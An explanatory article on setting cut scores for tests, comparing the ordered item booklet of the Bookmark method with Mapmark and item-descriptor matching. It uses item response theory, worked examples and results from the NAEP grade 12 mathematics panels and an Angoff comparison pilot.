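# Mapmark and item-descriptor matching as alternatives to the ordered item booklet

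## How does an ordered item booklet produce a cut score, and what does it leave out?

Standard setting means deciding which test scores belong to which level of performance. Schools use it to report pupils as Basic, Proficient or Advanced, and licensing boards use it to decide who passes. Usually a panel of people who know the subject recommends the boundaries, and an authority such as a state board of education accepts or changes them. Developers and regulators of AI models face a similar problem when they decide what result on a set of dangerous-capability tasks should trigger stronger safeguards.

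The Bookmark method is widely used in American state testing. Panelists work through a booklet of test questions arranged in order of difficulty and mark the page where a borderline test-taker's mastery ends. Mapmark and item-descriptor matching are closely related methods that use the same kind of booklet. The testing organisation ACT developed Mapmark for the 2005 grade 12 mathematics test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what pupils know. Item-descriptor matching came out of Maryland's state tests in the early 1990s.

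### The standard and the cut score

In everyday use, "standard" can mean either a performance standard or a cut score, which measurement specialists distinguish. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, take the distinction from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. A performance standard is the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, and a cut score is the point on the score scale that puts this concept into operation. A level descriptor links the two by describing in writing what someone at the level knows and can do. For example, NAEP's descriptor for a Basic reader in fourth grade calls for understanding a text's overall meaning and making simple inferences. The Proficient descriptor adds drawing conclusions and recognising cause and effect. Neither descriptor contains a number, so the panel has to set the cut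 score.

The panel translates a policy decision into a place on the scale, and this creates the categories. Cizek and colleagues stress that the panel is not searching for a boundary that already exists. A cut score can therefore be more or less defensible but never simply correct, and much of its defence rests on the procedure, that is, on the materials the panelists had and the question they answered.

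Since the 1970s the best-known procedure has been the Angoff method, which William Angoff outlined in 1971. Each panelist imagines a borderline test-taker, someone who only just qualifies for the level, and estimates how likely that person is to answer each item (a question or task) correctly. The sum of a panelist's estimates is the score the borderline test-taker should earn, and the average of these sums across panelists becomes the cut score. With three cut scores and a 60-item test, each panelist makes 180 estimates in every round. Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced the Bookmark method in 1996 partly to reduce that work, and 31 US states soon adopted it, according to *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (Lin, 2006).

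### Where an item sits on the scale

The booklet depends on item response theory, a family of statistical models that place items and test-takers on one scale and predict the chance of success. In the two-parameter version, a test-taker of ability θ (theta) succeeds on an item with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the chance is one half. An item with a large a separates people cleanly around that point, but when a is small, able people still fail fairly often and weak ones still succeed. Some versions of the formula, including the one in Cizek and colleagues, multiply a by 1.7, which only changes the units of a.

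A curve has no single location, so whoever builds the booklet has to choose a point on it. That choice is the response probability, or RP: the chance of success at which an item counts as located. Setting P equal to RP and solving for θ gives

θ = b + ln(RP/(1 − RP))/a

At an RP of 0.50 the logarithm is zero and the item sits at b. At 0.67, the usual Bookmark value, the logarithm is about 0.71, and every item moves up the scale by 0.71/a. Weakly discriminating items move further than sharply discriminating ones, which can change their order. For example, item A might have a = 2 and b = 0, and item B a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. At an RP of 0.50, B sits at −0.50 and A at 0, so B comes first in the booklet. At 0.67, A sits at 0.35 and B at 0.92, so A comes first. Changing the RP alone swaps the two items, at a value of about 0.58. On real tests the order changes only modestly. Lin cites a comparison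 of RPs of 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 in which the orderings correlated at between 0.93 and 0.99.

The case for 0.67 is partly technical. Huynh showed that a correct answer to an item of this kind provides the most statistical information at the ability where two thirds of test-takers answer correctly. But Kolstad (2018) points out in *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping* that the best value is close to 0.50 if incorrect answers count as well, and he concludes that no theory determines how high the RP should be. NAEP's history supports his conclusion. Its analysts began with 0.80 in reading, then dropped to 0.65 when too few mathematics items reached the top level, and its governing board later lowered the value to 0.50 for choosing example items at the Advanced level.

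### From descriptor to scale value

The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) describes a full Bookmark exercise that a committee of the council ran to set performance levels for two US surveys of adult literacy. One booklet in the exercise held 39 prose tasks. Four tasks from the 1992 survey are enough to show how the method works, using the locations that the report reproduces for them on a scale of 0 to 500.

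| Page | Task | Location at RP 0.50 | at RP 0.65 | at RP 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the country in a short article | 102 | 123 | 149 |
| 2 | Underline the sentence explaining an action in a short article | 169 | 194 | 224 |
| 3 | State in writing an argument made in a long newspaper story | 278 | 300 | 329 |
| 4 | Interpret a brief phrase from a lengthy news article | 378 | 398 | 424 |

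A panelist starts with the descriptor, which at the committee's Basic level describes a person who can find information in brief, commonplace texts but has difficulty drawing conclusions or identifying an implied theme. The panelist then turns to page 1 and asks whether a borderline reader at that level would get the task right about two times in three. The reader seems likely to meet that standard when identifying the country in a short article, and probably also when underlining a sentence in another short article. The task on page 3 is to write down an argument from a long story. The panelist might well decide that the borderline reader would succeed less than two times in three, and so place the bookmark on that page.

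Under the rule that Lin describes, the cut score is the location of the last item before the bookmark, which is 194 with an RP of 0.65. The panelist chooses the page, and the survey data and the RP determine the number. The worked example in Cizek and colleagues instead uses the location of the item on the marked page, which would give 300 here. A booklet of 39 tasks normally has much smaller gaps between items, but the choice of rule still matters wherever two neighbouring items lie far apart.

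Each panelist repeats the exercise for each higher level, and the panel completes the whole process in three rounds. Panelists work alone in the first round. Before the second, the five or six people at a table compare their bookmarks. Before the third, they also see impact data, the percentage of test-takers who would fall into each level. The median of the final placements, converted to scale scores, becomes the recommended cut score. An item worth several points has a page in the same booklet for each score point, placed according to the ability needed to earn it, so one panel can judge multiple-choice questions and long written answers together.

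The raw cut score can be much higher than the page numbers panelists mark. In an example from Cizek and colleagues' module, twelve panelists set the boundary for the minimal level on a 50-point British reading test for 11-year-olds. Two marked page 2, three marked page 5 and seven marked page 6. The locations of those items average −1.65 on the θ scale (the module prints −1.594), and the module converts its figure to a raw score of 15.25. The raw score is well above 6, the highest page marked, because a pupil at that ability also has some chance of answering the items on later pages correctly, and the expected score includes those chances.

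### Complaints against the booklet

The British booklet also illustrates the complaint behind Mapmark's item maps, that page order doesn't show how far apart the items are. Page 3 sits at −2.47 and page 4 at −1.51, a gap of almost one standard deviation of ability on the usual scaling, while pages 4, 5 and 6 lie within 0.03 of one another. Moving a bookmark by one page can therefore change the standard drastically or hardly at all. Page 6 sits slightly below page 5 because the module orders its pages by b but reads the cut score at an RP of 0.67, so the three panelists who stopped a page earlier than the majority set a higher cut score. Bookmark panels normally receive a table of item locations, but Schulz and Mitzel object in *The Mapmark Standard Setting Method* that differences in a column of figures are hard to keep track of and easy to ignore.

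Another objection, made by Forsyth in 1991, is that individual test items do not reliably support claims about mastery of any skill broader than the item itself. Schulz and Mitzel apply this to the booklet, where a panelist who sees an item below the bookmark may believe that the cut score requires mastery of the skill it represents. In their own test material, one group of NAEP geometry questions, all about angles, includes a question that asks pupils to mark off an arc with a protractor and another that asks for the angle between two bisectors. Success on the first is rather weak evidence of success on the second. Kolstad adds that an item's difficulty can be idiosyncratic, since a tempting wrong option may make an easy idea look hard. This seems the most serious of the objections, because the method asks panelists to reason from items to skills and they do so all the time.

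The remaining complaint is about the borderline test-taker and the probability judgment, and much of the evidence comes from Angoff panels. Education Week (1993) reported that a National Academy of Education panel reviewing NAEP's achievement levels found that the judges could not hold a consistent view of what a borderline student should be able to do. Lorrie Shepard, the study's principal investigator, said the judges differed from one another almost as much as students did on the whole test. She and two colleagues called the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed". Cizek and colleagues describe research in which even teachers who knew both the test and the pupils were poor at predicting borderline pupils' success rates.

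The Bookmark method eases this burden, since panelists no longer estimate a probability for every item. Lin reports one direct comparison on a 69-item grade 7 mathematics test. The cut scores set by eleven teachers using Bookmark had a standard deviation of 8.66 points, compared with 10.96 for twelve teachers using Angoff. The panels were small and both used simplified versions of their method, so the result is encouraging but tentative. A Bookmark panelist still has to imagine the borderline test-taker and decide whether that person's chance of success on an item is above or below two thirds.

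Changing the response probability (RP) criterion tests whether panelists can apply it consistently. Suppose a panelist has in mind a borderline test-taker of fixed ability. If the RP rises from 0.67 to 0.80, fewer items meet the stricter criterion, so the panelist should place the bookmark earlier. But each item's location also rises, and the two changes should roughly cancel, leaving the cut score where it was. Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues (2020), in *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, randomly assigned content experts to one value or the other and got substantially different cut scores. Lin cites an earlier study which concluded that panelists interpret the definition of mastery correctly. That may be so, but the experiment tests whether they apply the criterion consistently, which takes more than understanding it.

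If panelists leave their bookmarks in place when the RP changes, the cut score changes too. In the four-page booklet above, the bookmark on page 3 gives 169, 194 or 224, depending on the column. In Kolstad's illustration, the lower bookmark gives 162 at an RP of 0.50 and 175 at 0.65, and the upper one gives 252 and 286. A reanalysis of the 1992 literacy survey, which the National Research Council discusses, used the same answers at both RPs and put slightly more than 20 percent of adults in the lowest level with an RP of 0.80 and 9 percent with an RP of 0.50.

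In *Matching the Judgmental Task with Standard Setting Panelist Expertise*, Ferrara, Perie and Johnson draw a more radical conclusion from the research on probability judgments. They argue that panelists should work out what knowledge and skills an item demands, because most panelists are teachers or other subject experts, who are good at this.

Mapmark and item-descriptor matching both keep an ordered booklet but change the judgment that panelists make with it. Mapmark keeps the borderline test-taker and the probability criterion, but gives panelists predicted scores on groups of related items and charts that space items by their distance on the scale. Item-descriptor matching drops both and asks panelists which level descriptor each item fits best. Both methods still require someone to choose a response probability to order the pages and to turn a page into a scale value. Ferrara and colleagues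 accept that this choice may also influence the results of their method, item-descriptor matching.

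## How does a Mapmark panel get from an item map to a cut score?

ACT developed Mapmark because NAEP's grade 12 mathematics test needed new cut scores. In November 2001 the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, adopted a revised plan for what the mathematics tests should cover. According to NCES, the federal agency that publishes NAEP's results, the changes for grades 4 and 8 were small enough to keep the old score scales, but the grade 12 changes were larger. The new grade 12 test had more questions on algebra, data analysis and probability. It repeated many old questions, but The Nation's Report Card's *Executive Summary* explains that its results could not be reported on the old scale. The 1992 cut scores, set with a version of the Angoff method, were points on that scale, so they no longer applied to the grade 12 test. The National Academies noted that nearly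 25 years after 1992, NAEP was still using the original cut scores for all its other reading and mathematics results.

*Map-mark Standard Setting* (Schulz, 2004) presents Mapmark as the Bookmark method with item maps and domain scores added. A domain is a group of items that require the same kind of knowledge or skill. ACT at first planned to include domain scores only if its research showed that panelists could use them. Schulz and Mitzel, writing after the main meeting, suggest that domain scores may be Mapmark's most significant new feature. That seems right, since other panels had already used item maps and Mapmark's first round is close to an ordinary Bookmark exercise.

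The four-day meeting took place in St Louis in November 2004, with 31 panelists from 23 states. A little over half were teachers, about 15 percent were other educators and about 30 percent represented the general public. ACT divided them into two groups and gave each group about 60 percent of the items, with some items common to both. Within each group, panelists sat at tables of five or six. The level descriptors for Basic, Proficient and Advanced were ready before the meeting, so the panel only had to translate them into cut scores. Schulz and Mitzel disguised the scale in their published charts because the board had not yet adopted the results. The values below use this disguised scale and do not correspond to reported NAEP scores.

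### The item map and the skills review

An item map is a chart with the score scale running up its left edge and every item printed at its location on the scale, easiest at the bottom. Mapmark's main map has one row for every three points of the scale. Items of similar difficulty share a row, and stretches of the scale with no items are blank, so panelists can see gaps that the page numbers of an ordered item booklet don't show. The map also groups the items into four sets of columns, one for each subscale, or broad content area, of the NAEP test: number properties and operations, measurement and geometry, data analysis and probability, and algebra and functions.

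Each item has a short code. P6, for example, is an algebra question worth two points. Its first point is at 49 on the map and on page 33 of the booklet, and its second is at 76 and on page 71. After the first round, the panel's median cut score for Proficient was 72, between the two map positions. A pupil exactly at that cut score has a better than two-in-three chance of earning the first point, but a lower than two-in-three chance of earning the second.

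Before placing any bookmarks, panelists spent about nine hours working out what knowledge and skills the items require. They began as a whole group with questions that require a written answer. For a question worth several points, they identified what a pupil must know or do to earn each further point. They then worked through the remaining written-answer questions at their tables. After that, each panelist went through the whole booklet alone, starting from the easiest page and asking what each item required that easier items with similar content had not. Finally, panelists discussed the booklet page by page at their tables.

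Panelists used the map alongside the booklet, ticking off each item as they reached it. A panelist who has just read an algebra item can look down the algebra columns for the nearest easier one and see how far apart the two are on the map.

The long review also has to make up for the lack of an agreed, detailed description of the borderline test-taker. Panels using the Angoff method usually begin by writing one, because they must apply it to every item. Mapmark panelists are told only that the borderline test-taker is "just qualified" for the level, and each decides what this means while placing the bookmark. Schulz and Mitzel argue that the review makes this possible because it gives panelists an ordered account of skills to compare with the descriptors. Skipping the detailed description saves time, but two panelists can easily start with different borderline test-takers in mind, and the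 panel has to uncover those differences in later rounds.

### The first bookmark

In Round 1, panelists set a bookmark for Proficient, then Basic, then Advanced, reading only the descriptor for the level they are setting. They work through the booklet as a Bookmark panel would, with an RP of 0.67, but put the bookmark on the last item that the borderline pupil should have mastered. That item's location becomes the panelist's cut score. The rule Lin describes would give the same cut score from a bookmark placed one page later.

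Facilitators then warn panelists that neighbouring items may seem equally hard and that some may seem to be in the wrong order. Panelists should therefore read past the first item that looks too difficult and check whether the borderline pupil could master any later ones. Most will end up with a run of pages they are sure the pupil has mastered, a run they are sure the pupil has not, and an uncertain stretch in between where the bookmark belongs. After placing all three bookmarks, panelists check whether the distances between them fit the steps from one descriptor to the next.

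A bookmark can only produce a cut score at an item's location. Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, illustrates this with nine items, one of them worth two points. At a response probability of 0.67, they occupy ten locations on the θ scale, with none between 0.35 and 0.99. A panelist who believes the borderline pupil is at 0.7 cannot set the cut score there. Wyse expected the error to be small on NAEP, where each group had more than a hundred items spread along the scale. The error grows as the booklet gets shorter. Mapmark removes this restriction from Round 2 onward by having panelists choose a point on the scale directly.

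### Building the domains

ACT's research staff defined the 23 domains before the panel met, using methods similar to those in *A Domain-level Approach to Describing Growth in Achievement* (Schulz, Lee and Mullen, 2005). That study used NAEP's grade 8 mathematics test to see whether test data could support a common way of describing educational growth, in which pupils at a higher level can do everything pupils at a lower level can do and at least one thing more. Schulz, Lee and Mullen defined content domains that they expected to differ in difficulty, and teachers then reliably sorted the items into those domains by content.

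A useful domain has to make sense as content to someone who has not seen the difficulty figures, and it must also turn out easier or harder than its neighbours when pupils take the test. Cutting the ordered booklet into slices would produce groups of items that differ in difficulty, but the slices would not correspond to any skill, and a panelist would learn nothing from a score on one of them that they could not learn from the page numbers.

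For the grade 12 test, each of the 23 "teacher domains" had a title, a short description of what its items involve, and a few sample items. Each domain belonged to one of the test's four subscales, which ranged from four domains in number properties to eight in measurement and geometry. Some domains were too small or too similar to others to support their own score, so ACT merged seven pairs, such as angles with perimeter, area and volume. The other nine stayed separate, which left 16 "score domains".

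| Subscale | Score domains, roughly from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|
| Number properties and operations | Perform basic operations; determine correct operations; place value and notation; multistep problems |
| Measurement and geometry | Basic measurement; symmetry, motion and proportionality with identifying geometric objects; angles with perimeter, area and volume; coordinates with triangle properties; geometric relationships |
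| Data analysis and probability | Common data displays; elementary probability and sampling; central tendency with advanced data displays; abstract reasoning |
| Algebra and functions | Reading tables and graphs with algebraic expressions, equations and inequalities; systems of equations with slope and rates; creating and recognising expressions with advanced functions |

### The expected domain score

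An expected domain score is the percentage of a domain's points that a test-taker at a given scale value is predicted to earn. It comes from the same item response theory model that places the items on the map. For a domain of n items,

D(θ) = 100 × [E₁(θ) + E₂(θ) + … + Eₙ(θ)] / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

where E is the expected score on an item for a test-taker at θ, and m is the number of points the item is worth. For a one-point item, the expected score is simply the chance of success. For an item worth more, it is the chance of earning at least one point, plus the chance of earning at least two, and so on up to the maximum.

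Wyse tabulates expected scores for his nine items, which can serve as a small worked example. Suppose that items 1, 2, 4 and 9 form an easy domain and items 5, 6 and 7 form a hard domain worth three points. The easy domain is worth five points because item 9 is worth two. At θ = 0, the expected scores on its items are 0.761, 0.836, 0.780 and 1.653, which add up to 4.03, or 81 percent of the five points.

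| Domain | Expected points at θ = 0 | Domain score | Expected points at θ = 1 | Domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (items 1, 2, 4, 9) | 4.03 of 5 | 81% | 4.66 of 5 | 93% |
| Hard (items 5, 6, 7) | 0.59 of 3 | 20% | 1.87 of 3 | 62% |

The same rise in ability adds 12 percentage points to the expected score on the easy domain and more than 40 on the hard one. A curve of domain score against ability is steep only over part of the scale, and the test-taker is already past that part on the easy domain. Even at θ = −3, where a test-taker has practically no command of the material, the expected score on the hard domain is 9 percent, because the model allows for lucky guesses on two of its three items. Mapmark's facilitators therefore told panelists to think of acceptable performance on a scale that runs from guessing to 100 percent.

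The calculation is routine for current software. For example, the function described in R Documentation's *expected.test* returns the expected score at any θ for the items the user selects. It requires a fitted model for every item in the domain.

The formula for expected domain scores does not include a response probability. If ACT had ordered the booklet at 0.50 instead of 0.67, the items would have moved on the map, but the expected domain scores of a pupil at 72 on the scale would not have changed. Schulz and Mitzel therefore hoped that domain scores would reduce the effect of the response probability on the final cut scores. However, the materials marked 67 percent as a possible criterion for mastering a domain, with a horizontal line on the graphs, circles in the charts and highlighting in the tables. These marks drew panelists' attention to 67 percent, although panelists were free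 to judge 50 or 80 percent good enough for the borderline.

### Why the subscales could not do the job

ACT did not use scores on NAEP's four existing subscales, although that would have been much less work, and it showed the panel why. When it plotted the expected percentage correct on each subscale against ability, the curves were too close together. A panelist would already expect a better pupil to score higher in algebra, geometry and everything else, so the curves do not help them decide where Proficient begins.

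A rough average of the published domain scores at the Proficient boundary, ignoring the number of points in each domain, is about 71 percent for number properties and 53 or 54 percent for each of the other three subscales. The domain scores within data analysis vary much more, from 88 percent for common data displays to 63 for elementary probability and sampling, 44 for central tendency with advanced displays, and 16 for abstract reasoning. Averaging easy and hard skills together had removed the information that a panelist could use.

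Because the domains differ in difficulty, a level can be described by which domains pupils have and have not mastered. With 67 percent as the mastery criterion, a pupil at the Round 1 median for Basic has mastered two of the 16 domains, basic operations and common data displays. A pupil at the Proficient boundary has mastered seven, and a pupil at the Advanced boundary has mastered 14, all but geometric relationships and abstract reasoning. Schulz and colleagues had found the same pattern for grade 8, where higher levels went with mastery of more skills.

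Counting mastered domains discards a lot of information, though. In data analysis, pupils at the Basic and Proficient boundaries have both mastered common data displays and nothing else. But the pupil at the Proficient boundary has an expected score of 63 percent on elementary probability, compared with 35 percent for the pupil at the Basic boundary. The count misses this large difference because both scores are below the criterion of 67 percent, so it matters that Mapmark panelists see the percentages as well as the criterion line.

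### From domain scores to a new cut score

At the start of Round 2, panelists learn the median, highest and lowest cut scores from Round 1 for each level, and where their own falls. Schulz and Mitzel deliberately don't show them how the other panelists' cut scores are distributed, because a panelist who can count how many colleagues were higher or lower may simply move towards the group. They draw on James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, which argues that groups judge well when their members judge independently. Their statistical reason is that a panel whose members follow one another will tend towards the view of its most influential member, so another panel with a different leader would produce a different cut score.

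Panelists then study the domains in Domain Task 1. For each item in their booklet, grouped by domain, they mark whether they can see how it is like the other items in its domain. They also find the item on a new set of maps, one per subscale. Each column on these maps is a domain, and the columns run from the easiest domain on the left to the hardest on the right. Facilitators point out the vertical spread within each column. Items that clearly belong to the same domain can differ widely in difficulty, so no single item reliably indicates how hard the skill is. This Mapmark exercise is meant to answer Forsyth's objection that single items cannot support claims about broader skills.

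The maps also help panelists see where a domain score comes from. If most of a domain's items lie below the cut score, its expected score is above 67 percent. If most lie above, it is below 67 percent, and if they are evenly split, it is near 67 percent. For example, the items in Wyse's hard domain sit at 0.99, 1.04 and 1.23. At θ = 1, one item is just below and two are above, and the expected score is 62 percent. Facilitators also explain that the items on the map are only a sample of those that could have represented the skill, so even a domain score is not perfectly reliable.

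In Domain Task 2, panelists review the 16 domain scores at the Round 1 median and mark whether each should be lower, is OK or should be higher for a borderline pupil. They repeat this for each level, making 48 judgments in all. Schulz and Mitzel acknowledge that the task resembles the Angoff method, since panelists are again judging how well a borderline pupil should do. But here they respond to percentages supplied by the model instead of producing their own, and each percentage is for a skill measured by several items.

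Panelists use the domain score chart to turn these reactions into a number. The chart has a row for each point on the scale, from ten points below the panel's lowest cut score to ten points above its highest, and a column for each domain. The table below shows part of the chart for Proficient. Round 1 cut scores ranged from 55 to 88, with a median of 72. One panelist, a representative of the general public, had a cut score of 81.

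| Domain | 55 (lowest) | 72 (median) | 81 (one panelist) | 88 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perform basic operations | 81% | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| Place value and notation | 44% | 69% | 83% | 90% |
| Multistep problems | 20% | 45% | 63% | 73% |
| Elementary probability and sampling | 40% | 63% | 74% | 80% |
| Abstract reasoning (data analysis) | 7% | 16% | 27% | 36% |
| Systems of equations, slope and rates | 29% | 49% | 66% | 77% |
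| Geometric relationships | 3% | 8% | 21% | 40% |

The panelist at 81 can now see what the nine points above the median mean in practice. Moving the boundary from 72 to 81 raises the expected score on multistep problems from 45 to 63 percent, and on abstract reasoning from 16 to 27 percent. It lifts elementary probability and sampling past 67 percent, and also angles with perimeter, area and volume, so a borderline pupil would have mastered nine domains instead of seven. The expected score on basic operations barely changes. A teacher can use the descriptor to discuss whether a pupil who only just counts as Proficient should solve most multistep problems or a little under half, which is much easier than discussing whether the cut score should be 72 or 81.

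In the simplest cases, a panelist who marked nearly everything OK in Domain Task 2 should recommend a scale value close to the median, and one who marked nearly everything "higher" should look further up the chart. Panelists choose alone, write down the scale value, and circle it on the chart and the item map.

### When the domains disagree

Most of the instruction time for this step was spent on a harder case, in which a panelist has marked some domains "higher" and others "lower". Suppose a panelist thinks a borderline Proficient pupil should score about 60 percent on multistep problems, where the median implies 45, but that 60 percent is also enough for place value and notation, where the median implies 69. In the chart, 60 percent on multistep problems falls between 79 and 80 on the scale, while 60 percent on place value falls between 65 and 66. At 80, the pupil's expected score on place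 value is 82 percent, and at 66, the expected score on multistep problems is 36 percent.

No row of the chart will satisfy this panelist, because the model computes every column from the same ability value, θ. As θ rises, all the domain scores rise, though at different rates. How pupils in general performed determines which domain scores share a row. The panelist can choose a higher or lower row but cannot raise one domain score while lowering another. Any single cut score on a single scale carries this restriction, including one set by the Bookmark method. Bookmark panelists see its effect only as scattered pages that seem to be in the wrong order, which they may put down to quirks of the individual questions.

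Facilitators told panelists to use their own judgment, starting with the level descriptor. If the descriptor emphasizes solving multistep problems more than notation, the first domain should count for more. Our imaginary panelist might then choose 77, where the expected scores are 55 and 77 percent.

The technical advice was to give less weight, other things being equal, to domains with few items, because their scores are less reliable, and to domains with very high or very low expected scores. Panelists were to concentrate on scores near 67 percent, or on those that change most as the cut score moves. For example, the expected score for basic operations is 95 percent at every point on the scale from 87 to 92, so a strong opinion that 95 percent is right doesn't help a panelist choose among those cut scores. The expected score for multistep problems rises by about two percentage points with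 each point on the scale, so an opinion about that domain is far more informative.

This is statistically sound, but it gives less weight to some domains, including the very hard ones, which a descriptor may mention precisely because they distinguish the level. The two technical criteria also pick out different domains. Around the median, place value is closest to 67 percent, but multistep problems and systems of equations change more between 72 and 81. Schulz and Mitzel give no rule for combining these considerations, so a panelist who follows the advice carefully still has to make the final judgment unaided.

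Panelists who were not comfortable with the domain scores could recommend the scale value of their Round 1 bookmark again in Round 2.

### Discussion and impact data

In Round 3, panelists use the item-level and domain-level materials together. They receive a new item map and domain score charts with the Round 2 results marked. They also get their booklets back and flag the pages that correspond to the highest and lowest cut scores for each level. The flags show them which items are in dispute.

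The whole panel first meets for a discussion. Facilitators return to the difference between a borderline pupil and a typical pupil at the same level, using the domain curves to show how much performance rises between one boundary and the next. They remind panelists that even an expected score of 20 percent can represent some knowledge of a domain, and that it matters little whether a cut score falls just above or just below a particular item. The two groups then separate, and for about 90 minutes panelists take turns explaining how they chose their bookmarks in Round 1 and their scale values in Round 2, and what they are thinking of using next.

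The discussion is meant to let panelists share their reasons and learn from one another's experience, but the instructions tell them not to press others to choose the same cut score, and not to give way themselves. Each panelist then works alone and tests a possible cut score in two ways. In the booklet, the panelist looks at all the items located at or below the cut score and asks whether a borderline pupil should have mastered them. In the domain score chart, the panelist asks whether the scores in the row for that cut score are acceptable, and which domains should be at 67 percent or more. If the cut score seems right in the booklet but wrong in the chart, the panelist should reconsider it.

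Panelists first see impact data between Rounds 3 and 4. They learn what percentage of pupils would be at each level, and what percentage below Basic, if the Round 3 medians became the cut scores. They discuss whether the figures are surprising and how much allowance to make for pupils who were short of time or did not try hard on a test that does not count for them. Facilitators stress that the descriptors concern what pupils should be able to do, and that this takes priority over how many currently can. In Round 4, panelists independently make their final recommendations, and the medians go to the governing board as the panel's result.

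Mapmark presents impact data late so that the content of the test shapes the cut scores first. A Bookmark panel sees impact data after two rounds of item judgments. A Mapmark panel sees them only after it has completed three rounds and compared its cut scores with the test content at two levels of detail. Members who then lower a standard because too few pupils meet it know which skills they are no longer requiring.

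### Subjects less orderly than mathematics

All of Round 2 depends on having domains that make sense as content and differ widely in difficulty. Schulz and Mitzel doubt that every subject has such domains. Mathematics is generally thought to be the most hierarchical school subject, with later skills built on earlier ones, and they expect suitable domains to be harder to find in reading. Easy and hard texts both require readers to find the main idea and draw inferences, so items on each skill may be spread over the whole scale, and the two domain curves could nearly coincide. The domain scores would then have the same weakness as NAEP's subscales.

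They think some of the method would still work. Panelists might still use percentage scores on domains of similar difficulty, provided they understood the domains well and could say what a borderline pupil should score on each. Grouping related items on the map would still discourage them from reading too much into a single item. But nobody could describe each level by which domains its pupils have and have not mastered, which was much of the reason for building domains.

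Their preferred remedy is for test developers to choose an ordered set of skills when they plan a test, and then write items to match. The expected order could come from when schools teach each skill or from a theory of how pupils learn it. ACT, by contrast, had to find its domains in a test that others had already designed. Another remedy is to change the feedback. Wyse describes a variation of Mapmark in which panelists receive samples of pupils' work at points along the scale instead of domain scores. This version does not need domains that differ in difficulty, but panelists must judge for themselves what the pupils in the samples can do.

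## What did the NAEP trials show about Mapmark?

ACT tested Mapmark several times before the St Louis meeting. In the notice for a talk in September 2004, Schulz listed two field trials with ten panelists each, a study with 20, and a pilot that compared 21 panelists using Mapmark with 20 using a version of the Angoff method. Together with the operational meeting that November, these studies give some evidence on whether domain scores change panelists' minds and whether Mapmark and the Angoff method lead to the same cut scores.

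### Domain scores and the response probability

ACT's early studies used different response probabilities (RPs), so they tested the hope that domain scores would weaken the RP's influence on the final cut scores. In the first field trial and in a study of grade 8 mathematics, both with an RP of 0.67, Schulz and Mitzel found that cut scores dropped by 3 to 10 points after Round 1. With an RP of 0.5, cut scores rose by 5 to 13 points.

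One would expect this pattern if panelists do not fully adjust their bookmarks to the RP. A high RP then produces a high cut score in Round 1, and panelists lower it because the domain scores at that cut score look too demanding for a borderline pupil. With a low RP, the domain scores look too lenient, and panelists raise the cut score.

The movements were too small to make the studies' results agree. Schulz and Mitzel concede that the final cut scores were not comparable, and they estimate that domain scores can compensate for a difference of about 0.1 or less in the RP. That might be enough for a choice between 0.60 and 0.67. The difference between 0.5 and 0.67 is larger, so choosing between them still means choosing between different standards.

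The later studies fit this account less well. The pilot also used an RP of 0.67, but its cut scores for Basic and Proficient rose by a few points after Round 1 instead of falling. Schulz and Mitzel point out that these cut scores started lower than the operational panel's and ended very close to where that panel began. They interpret this as the domain scores moving two separate panels towards similar cut scores. They may be right, but panelists also learned the group's median between rounds and heard one another's reasons. Schulz and Mitzel describe no panel that went through the same rounds without domain scores, so it is hard to say how much of the change the domain scores caused.

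### The pilot against an Angoff panel

Wyse gave the fullest analysis of the pilot, using data he obtained for his dissertation at Michigan State University. Each method had two groups of ten or eleven panelists. One group worked with 107 items and the other with 109, with 39 items in common. For items worth several points, the Angoff panelists estimated a borderline pupil's average score. The cut scores below are on a scale of 100 to 400 and are shown with the percentage of pupils at or above each one.

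| Level | Mapmark, Round 1 | Angoff, Round 1 | Angoff, Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 243 (60%) | 249 (54%) | 244 (59%) |
| Proficient | 266 (34%) | 286 (15%) | 280 (20%) |
| Advanced | 312 (2.7%) | 318 (1.5%) | 308 (3.7%) |

The methods disagreed most at Proficient, where more than twice as many pupils would have reached Mapmark's first cut score as Angoff's. Chance differences between panelists probably don't explain the gap. The individual cut scores in Wyse's tables show that the two Mapmark groups had medians within three points of each other at every level, and the averages of the two Angoff groups were about as close, but the two methods were 20 points apart. A panel's cut score can therefore be highly repeatable and still depend heavily on the method.

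Within each panel, the Mapmark panelists disagreed more than the Angoff panelists about the Basic and Proficient cut scores. In Round 1, the standard deviations for Mapmark were about 15 points at Basic and 12 at Proficient, compared with 11 and 8 for Angoff. At Advanced, the Mapmark panelists disagreed less, with a standard deviation of 9 points compared with 12 for Angoff. These results are less favourable to the bookmark task than the small comparison that Lin reported, in which Bookmark cut scores varied less.

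The gap at Proficient narrowed in later rounds, as the Angoff cut score fell six points and Mapmark's rose slightly. By then the Angoff panelists had also received feedback, including charts showing which item ratings would be consistent with a given point on the scale.

### How far gaps between items matter

Wyse asked how far a Round 1 cut score could be from the one the panelist intended, because a bookmark can set a cut score only at an item's location. Mapmark uses the location of the last mastered item, so gaps between items can make the cut score lower than the panelist intended but never higher. Averaging over a panel does not remove this error.

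Wyse found the largest possible error by measuring the distance from each bookmarked item to the next one up. This distance was between 1 and 4 points for individual panelists and averaged 1.7 points at Basic, 1.9 at Proficient and 1.4 at Advanced. Raising the group's cut scores by these averages, rounded to whole points, would reduce the share of pupils at or above Basic by 2.2 percentage points, Proficient by 2.3 and Advanced by 0.2. The effect at Advanced is small because few pupils score in that range. The largest effect for any individual panelist was 4.5 percentage points, for two who set Proficient at 247 when the next item was at 251.

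These are upper limits, and they apply only to Round 1. They support Wyse's expectation that the problem would be minor in a booklet this long.

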